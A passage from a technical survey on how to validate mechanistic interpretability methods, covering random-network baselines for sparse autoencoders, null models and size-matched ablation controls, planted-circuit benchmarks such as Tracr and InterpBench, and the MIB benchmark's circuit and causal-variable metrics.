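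In the more realistic setting, some features were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

An SAE can explain most of the variance by finding the few most common features and roughly approximating the rest. The researchers drew each feature's probability of being active from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², so the most common 9% of features account for 1 − 10⁻⁰·³⁹, or about 59%, of all activations.

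Common features are only part of the explanation. When all features were equally likely to be active, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance.

On real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at or above 0.8. The frozen encoder fixes at random which patterns each feature responds to, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

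| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing some features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The paper's main result is that random baselines nearly match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

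These figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline achieves all of them. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature originally at right angles to it. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the scores only to 0.68 for causal editing and 0.64 for sparse probing, so the freedom to turn explains only part of the result.

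The interpretability comparison has a different weakness because both decoder baselines train the encoder normally. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairest test of labels. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

An edit with no effect would get a causal editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. In layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, but this near-tie mostly shows that no version could edit facts well.

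Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but the margins on sparse probing are small for a test meant to show that an SAE has found the network's own features. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

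### Which errors a random control can catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail. A random control helps with some of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Does a random control catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of comparisons | Partly, if the null model goes through the same search |
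| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No, because a bad fit can still beat a random network |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Usually not, because all of them can beat a random network |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The score measures something other than what the researcher claims | Often, if the claim is that training produced the result |

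The SAE results on random transformers mainly reflect a mismatch between measurement and conclusion, because researchers measured how easy features are to label and took this as evidence of learned computation. But a random control doesn't reveal every such mismatch. If a probe works much better on a trained network than on random ones, the information it detects probably comes from training, but the network may still not use it.

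The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny model that, like Wang and colleagues' example, contains duplicate circuits. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone is perfectly faithful, and comparing the model with random networks can't help us choose between them. But if we intervene by setting A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, whereas a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the effect of every such change.

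### Label scores that disappear on new text

Estimation error can produce impressive labels even when the network isn't random. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to label single weights in four small transformers. Two were sparse, with about 98–99% of their weights forced to zero during training, and two were dense.

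They set each weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured the share of lost performance that came back (recovery). They then measured the same share with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply (inverse). The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if the score is at least 0.75.

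A rule that is true at a random 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the loss, and its opposite would recover about 60%, so the rule would score 0.4. The researchers rejected rules that apply to more than half of all positions, so a random rule should score at most about 0.5. But they kept the best of up to 100 rules, and for weights with tiny effects the scores are so noisy that a bad rule can pass by luck, so they tested the chosen rules again on new text, first on one slice and then on ten others.

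| Model | Same text | One new slice | Average of ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, almost all the apparently interpretable weights disappeared. The last column also uses a stricter standard, which requires a weight's average to be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. This probably explains part of the fall in all four models. A separate measure of reliability supports this conclusion. In the sparse models, around 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with 47% in Pythia-70M. A single test on new text would not have revealed much of this.

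The labels that survived describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. All the slices came from the same kind of text, so the labels might fail on other kinds. The pass rate varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

### Choosing a null model

Null models differ in what they keep from the trained network, so they answer different questions.

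| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Would the architecture and the input give this result without training? |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block with new random weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Was the result there before the network learned the task? |
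| Network trained on something else | Is the result specific to this training? |
| Shuffled labels | Is the link to the labels stronger than chance? |
| Size-matched change | Would any disturbance this large do the same damage? |

A partly trained checkpoint can be an especially informative control. For example, Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps fitted a model that had not yet learned the task.

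A null model that is easy to beat can make a weak result look strong. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks that solve equations describing how a quantity varies over space and time. One possible test compares each concept with a version whose values are shuffled between positions. Every concept in the study easily passed this test, because shuffling makes the values jagged, while even a random network computes many smooth functions. The paper instead requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. This is a much better comparison, although with only 20 to 23 null networks, the threshold depends heavily on the highest one or two scores.

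*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) similarly uses two comparisons when predicting human brain responses from small language models. It tests untrained models to measure how well the architecture, tokenization and fitted prediction step work without language-model training. It also compares models trained on stories with models trained on code to find out what kind of training matters.

How researchers randomise the weights also matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the initial weights did. Comparing the trained model only with its initial weights would therefore have made training look more important.

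### Size-matched removals

Ablation needs a different control, because the damage it causes might come from disturbing the network rather than from losing what a component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates these two causes in an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, an alternative to attention for passing information along a sequence.

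Suppose a block outputs (3, −1, 0) and its average output is (1, 1, 0). Mean ablation changes the output by (−2, 2, 0). The size-matched null shuffles these numbers between channels, for example into (0, −2, 2), and applies that change instead. Both changes have the same size and occur in the same place, but the shuffled one is unrelated to what the block computed. The content effect is the damage from mean ablation minus the damage from the shuffled change.

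On 50,000 images, ablating single blocks in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Shuffled changes did practically the same damage. The average content effect, which is the difference between the two, was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The same test did detect a content effect in DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, where the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled changes.

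Part of this contrast arises because MambaVision loses so little accuracy when any one block is disrupted. Kousar and Zia therefore also divided the typical size of the content effect by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T (another attention-only classifier) and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, content matters about as much in MambaVision as in Swin-T.

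The null can itself be misleading. When Kousar and Zia used a single random shuffle, the first block of Swin-T appeared to have a content effect of 1.65 points, but this fell to 0.32 when they averaged over ten shuffles. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change reduced performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4, possibly because shuffling can put large values into channels that are normally small. They checked for this problem in MambaVision with a second null that keeps every number in its channel but randomly reverses signs, and the average result was nearly the same.

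Ablating all six attention blocks together in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, even when the researchers used the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage so that the changes still reinforced one another. The attention blocks' computation therefore matters a great deal, but ablating one block at a time hides most of its effect because the remaining blocks compensate.

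## Benchmarks with known mechanisms and standard metrics

A random network lacks the mechanism that a researcher claims to have found. Researchers can also build a network that implements a mechanism they chose, then check whether a method recovers it. These networks provide ground truth, but they are small and artificial. Other benchmarks use ordinary trained models, where the mechanism is unknown, so researchers have to compare methods by the effects of interventions.

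### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Tracr uses MLP layers for operations on single positions and attention heads for operations that combine several positions. It gives each variable in the program its own dimensions in the residual stream.

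The earlier example program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", needs one MLP and one attention head. The MLP writes 1 at every position that holds an "x" and 0 everywhere else. The attention head then attends equally to all positions up to the current one, so it outputs the average of these numbers, which is the required fraction. The researcher knows what each component does because the compiler put it there, but which connections count as necessary still depends on the type of ablation.

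Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features share dimensions (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *INTERPBENCH*). A discovery method tuned on compiled networks could rely on these peculiarities.

### Training a network to follow a chosen mechanism

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to follow known circuits. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and one is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training method builds on interchange intervention training (Geiger et al., 2022), which adjusts a network's weights until a chosen location behaves like a given variable. DAS, by comparison, searches for such a location without changing the weights.

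The researchers first match each attention head and MLP in the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some heads are left without a match. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

1. For the behaviour loss, the network runs on an ordinary input and the loss penalises wrong answers.
2. For the interchange loss, the researchers pick a base and a source, swap a component in the compiled model and its match in the new network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
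3. For the strictness loss, they swap a component that has no match and penalise any change from the right answer for the base.

The strictness loss is new, and it is necessary because the interchange loss can be zero even when components outside the circuit affect the output. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and the circuit assigns this to component A. The network could learn A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and output their sum. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping A gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which matches the circuit, so the interchange loss is zero. Swapping B gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5, and the strictness loss penalises this change.

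Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until all swaps of both kinds gave the right output on validation data. They then measured how often swapping each component changed the output. Many components outside the circuit had an effect in networks trained without the strictness loss, but such components had very little effect in networks trained with it.

The separation also held under mean ablation but not under zero ablation, probably because a component outside the circuit can add the same amount to the output on every input. Swapping and averaging activations preserve this constant, but zero ablation removes it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

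They ran five discovery methods on the 16 networks and used AUC to measure how well each one ranked the circuit's edges above the others. ACDC, which intervenes on edges, and EAP-IG, which relies on gradients, did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Edge-SP was close behind, and plain EAP did poorly.

ACDC also beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison that used hand-made circuits as the ground truth, the two methods performed about equally well.

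However, the ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until no swap gave a wrong output. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary model.

### MIB's circuit track

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks include IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. Every prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the replacement activations, so the methods' scores cannot differ because of different prompts. The final scores come from a private test set.

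In the circuit track, a method usually gives every component or edge an importance score. MIB then builds nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, and resamples everything else from the partner prompt. If a method keeps only some of a component's dimensions, that component's edges count in proportion to the fraction kept. For example, keeping 192 of 768 dimensions in a component with 40 outgoing edges counts as 10 edges.

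For each circuit, MIB computes f, the faithfulness score with a baseline from the section on ablation. It is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one. The performance measure is the logit difference between the prompt's right answer and the partner prompt's. Two metrics summarise f over the range of circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If wᵢ is the width of each size range and fᵢ the faithfulness in it, we can approximate the areas by

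CPR = Σ wᵢfᵢ

CMD = Σ wᵢ|1 − fᵢ|

The table gives invented results for two methods, using only three size ranges.

| Share of edges kept | Width | f, method A | f, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10–50% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 50–100% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Method A has a CPR of 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.91 and a CMD of 0.05 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.09. Method B has a CPR of 0.15 + 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.55 and a CMD of 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55. B has the higher CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, which also makes them a worse description of the model. If f never exceeds 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR and the two metrics rank methods identically.

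*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. The table shows CMD for one entry and several standard methods, along with their AUC for finding planted edges in InterpBench, which MIB uses as an additional test.

| Method | InterpBench AUC (higher is better) | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | CMD, multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
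|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Filtering unstable edges | Not reported | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The entry in the last row, by Nikankin and colleagues, starts from EAP-IG scores. It recalculates them on many resamples of the training prompts and discards edges whose effect changes sign between resamples. It also controls the share of edges with positive effects and uses an optimisation method to assemble the circuit. It had the best or nearly the best CMD in most of the settings it was submitted for, but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

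The best entry on CPR averaged the edge scores from four methods and reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. Only three teams entered this track, and most tested only some of the models. The leaderboard stayed open after the results appeared in November 2025, so later entries may have changed the ranking.

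A method's two scores can also come from different circuits. For IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG on inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single set of circuits can have both scores, because CMD is always at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1. A method that scores well on both metrics therefore hasn't necessarily found one circuit that does.

### MIB's causal-variable track

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as the 1 carried in an addition. A team submits a reversible map F from activations to new coordinates and a list of the coordinates that should hold the variable. MIB swaps the listed coordinates, as in DAS, and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

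The table shows results for Llama-3.1 as percentages. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in parentheses is for the best layer.

| What the method swaps | A city's country | The carried 1 | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| Selected ordinary dimensions | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| Selected SAE features | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
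| A subspace found by DAS | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with one nonlinear step | 70 (79) | 53 (65) | Not reported |
| DAS with a small network | 70 (78) | Not reported | 81 (94) |

In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, these SAEs did not separate the variables better than the model's own coordinates did, though other SAEs might. Averaged over layers, selected SAE features scored lower than selected ordinary dimensions in all 12 comparisons. In the best layer, the SAE features scored higher in three, each time by one point. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the same procedure chose which features or dimensions to swap.

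The last two rows come from the only team that entered this track. Their gains on facts about cities are large, but Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues showed. The team used the small network only during training, which may limit this problem. Training the same maps on a version of Llama-3.1 with random weights would check for it directly.

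Low scores are also hard to interpret, because MIB tests for variables that the models may not use. In Gemma-2, no method exceeded 44% for the carried 1, even in its best layer. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or Gemma-2 may add numbers without using it.

### Testing the metrics themselves

A metric should give good scores to correct explanations and bad scores to wrong ones. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty metrics on ten systems with well-understood explanations. The systems include a gas of simulated particles that approximately follows the ideal gas law, a Tracr transformer that ranks tokens, and a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. For each system, the researchers also made wrong explanations by changing the system, the explanation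 or the alignment map between them.

Metrics that compare only ordinary outputs could not tell apart different mechanisms with the same outputs. Several based on information theory gave bad scores to correct explanations. Metrics based on causal abstraction were the most reliable, so Méloux and colleagues compared several versions of them, including a new one called the causal abstraction error (CAE):

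CAE = average of D(E under ν, τ(M under μ))

M is the system, E is the explanation, and τ is the alignment map. μ is an intervention on the system, ν is the matching intervention on the explanation, and D measures how much the two results differ. CAE is the average violation of the commuting condition. Unlike IIA's interventions, those in CAE can set variables to values that did not come from another input. They also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, and in those cases the explanation predicts no change.

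The researchers then designed six small examples in which a wrong explanation is hard to notice.

| What is wrong with the explanation | IIA | CAE, left-out parts undisturbed | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out factor scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A left-out backup path can set the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong | Missed | Detected | Detected |
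| A side effect appears as a cause | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The rule is wrong for values that never occur | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A real intermediate cause appears as a side effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The third example shows how IIA can fail to detect a wrong intermediate value. The system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, but the explanation uses m = 3x and outputs (2/3)m + 3. For a source input of x = 3, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation. IIA copies each model's own value without comparing the two, so both output 9. CAE sets m to 6 in both, so the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. It is debatable whether this error is serious, because the explanation becomes correct if the alignment map multiplies m by 1.5.

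Two of the results for IIA are surprising. In the last example, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and outputs 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation gives the output as 3x + 2 and does not use m. With x = 1 as the base and m taken from x = 2, the system outputs 8 and the explanation gives 5, so an ordinary interchange intervention should detect the error. It should also miss the error involving values that never occur, because it only uses values from real inputs. The study's version of IIA probably differs from the usual one, so its score of two out of six may not apply to IIA as DAS uses it.

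CAE detected all six errors, but Méloux and colleagues designed both the metric and the examples. Only two of the ten larger systems have left-out parts to disturb, so evidence for the feature that distinguishes the full CAE is limited. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly testing metrics blind.

Disturbing left-out parts can also make a correct explanation look wrong. In the second example, the backup path becomes active only when a disturbance makes two left-out variables differ. An explanation that ignores this path correctly describes the system's normal behavior, although it is wrong about what the system could do. The dormant pathways in the section on misleading interventions pose the same problem.

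For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to reliably distinguish correct from wrong explanations, but rare errors require more. A 95% chance of seeing an error at least once requires 29 interventions if the error appears in one out of 10, and 2,995 if it appears in one out of 1,000. In tests on Tracr transformers of different sizes, the required number also depended on how rare the error was.

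### Whether interpretable features are useful

Researchers also judge SAEs by whether people can understand their features and whether those features can be used to control the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested how closely these two criteria are related. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels.

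Their interpretability score is the share of held-out passages for which a language model, given a feature's label, correctly predicts whether the feature is active. To measure usefulness, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while it wrote a response. A language model then gave the response separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

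Kendall's τ, calculated over every pair of SAEs, is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if it always steers worse. It was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative for the two least sparse groups.

They then chose features for steering by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This roughly doubled the average steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. The paper reports that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection (τ = −0.069). But this second figure measures how interpretability relates to the percentage improvement in steering, not to the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve, which may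 partly explain why the link disappeared.

The first result alone shows that a good label score only weakly predicts a good steering score. Neither score shows whether the model normally uses the feature, because steering can push a model into states it would not reach on its own.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) proposes a comparison closer to the model's own computation. For the IOI task, it uses labels to build features for the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names, then judges SAEs in GPT-2 small against them. Three tests measure whether the SAE features carry the information the task needs, whether editing a few of them changes the name or order as intended, and whether their meanings match these properties.

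The SAEs found interpretable features but were worse than the labelled features at controlling the model. When an activation contained two properties, an SAE often learned only the one with the slightly larger effect on it. SAEs also split simple binary properties, such as the order of the names, into many features with no clear meaning. The labelled features are a substitute for ground truth, so the comparison could undervalue an SAE that breaks the task into different but useful features.

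### What each metric can miss

| Metric | What it measures | What it needs | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on planted circuits | Whether a method ranks true edges above others | A network with a known circuit | Failures that occur only in ordinary trained models |
| CPR | How strongly circuits favour the right answer | Paired prompts and an ablation method | Circuits that favour the answer more than the model does |
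| CMD | How closely circuits match the model's average preference | Paired prompts and an ablation method | A different algorithm with the same preference, or errors on single prompts that cancel out |
| IIA | Whether swaps change the output as predicted | An algorithm and an alignment map | Wrong intermediate values and influences from outside the explanation |
| CAE | How far predictions differ from results across many interventions | An algorithm and a complete alignment map | Rare errors, or a contrived map that makes a wrong algorithm fit |
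| Label score | Whether a label predicts when a feature is active | Text and a judge | A feature that the model doesn't use |
| Steering score | Whether amplifying a feature has the intended effect | Prompts and a judge | An effect that doesn't occur in normal use |

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader standards, under which interpretability methods should produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a specific test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if researchers can use it to identify inputs on which the model will fail before anyone has seen the failure.

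One of their examples is a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish word for "the". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could respond to either property. If it responds to the profession, the model is biased, but if it responds to a stated gender, the model may be working correctly. Only data that includes female doctors or men in other jobs can show which property the neuron responds to. They also cite a refusal feature that an SAE found in chat conversations but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

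These standards do not replace the metrics in the table, because they don't give a score for comparing two methods, but they show what the metrics leave out. IIA and CAE make a claim falsifiable, and MIB's private test set checks one kind of reproducibility, but none of the metrics requires a researcher to predict a new failure of the model. Such predictions would be especially useful for auditing, and researchers can check them without knowing the mechanism.

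### Whether results on small networks carry over

The main objection to planted mechanisms is that methods that succeed on them may not work on ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each performs only one task. The networks have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. Their circuits also consist of whole heads and MLPs, while a language model may spread a computation across parts of many components.

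MIB's results give some support to this objection. On InterpBench, EAP with mean ablation found planted edges better than EAP-IG on inputs, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.71. On the ordinary models, it had a worse CMD, which is MIB's main measure, in 10 of 11 settings, so a researcher using InterpBench to choose between the two methods would have picked the one that did worse by CMD. The comparison is not clean, because CMD measures behaviour instead of edges and uses resampling, which suits a method that also resamples.

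Gupta and colleagues reply that their benchmark is a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on these simple networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This is persuasive when the cause of the failure also exists in larger models. For example, Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps failed on small networks with known algorithms and also on language models, so the failure on small networks was a useful warning.

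The reply is weaker when a method fails for a reason specific to the planted network. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, plain EAP did poorly, possibly because the gradients were tiny. In MIB, however, EAP with resampling had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama-3.1, close to the best scores. Researchers therefore need to check why a method failed on a planted mechanism before they treat the failure as a good reason to distrust it elsewhere.

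Success on these benchmarks is weaker evidence than failure, because a small network with one task lacks many of the difficulties of a language model, such as backup components and features that share dimensions. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks that each contain several circuits, and planting variables in subspaces instead of whole heads. Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a pretrained language model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways. The rest of the model stays realistic, but researchers know the ground truth only for the part they added.
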